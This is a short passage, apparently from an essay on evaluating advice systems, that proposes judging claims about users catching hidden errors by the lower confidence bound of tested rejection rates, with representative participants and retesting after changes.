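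A sensible rule would be to assume that everyone follows advice with hidden errors, and to rely on users' judgment only where a developer has tested it. Shinde and colleagues propose a standard of evidence for the backup systems of driverless vehicles that would also suit these tests. They would judge a system by the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate, and would reject any claim that omits the conditions, the definition of failure or the sample size. By that standard, a developer who claimed that 90% of users reject a kind of dangerous advice would need a test in which at least 29 people all rejected it, or a larger test if a few did not. The participants would have to resemble the product's users and believe that the advice was meant for them. The developer would also need to repeat the test after any change that could make the system more persuasive.
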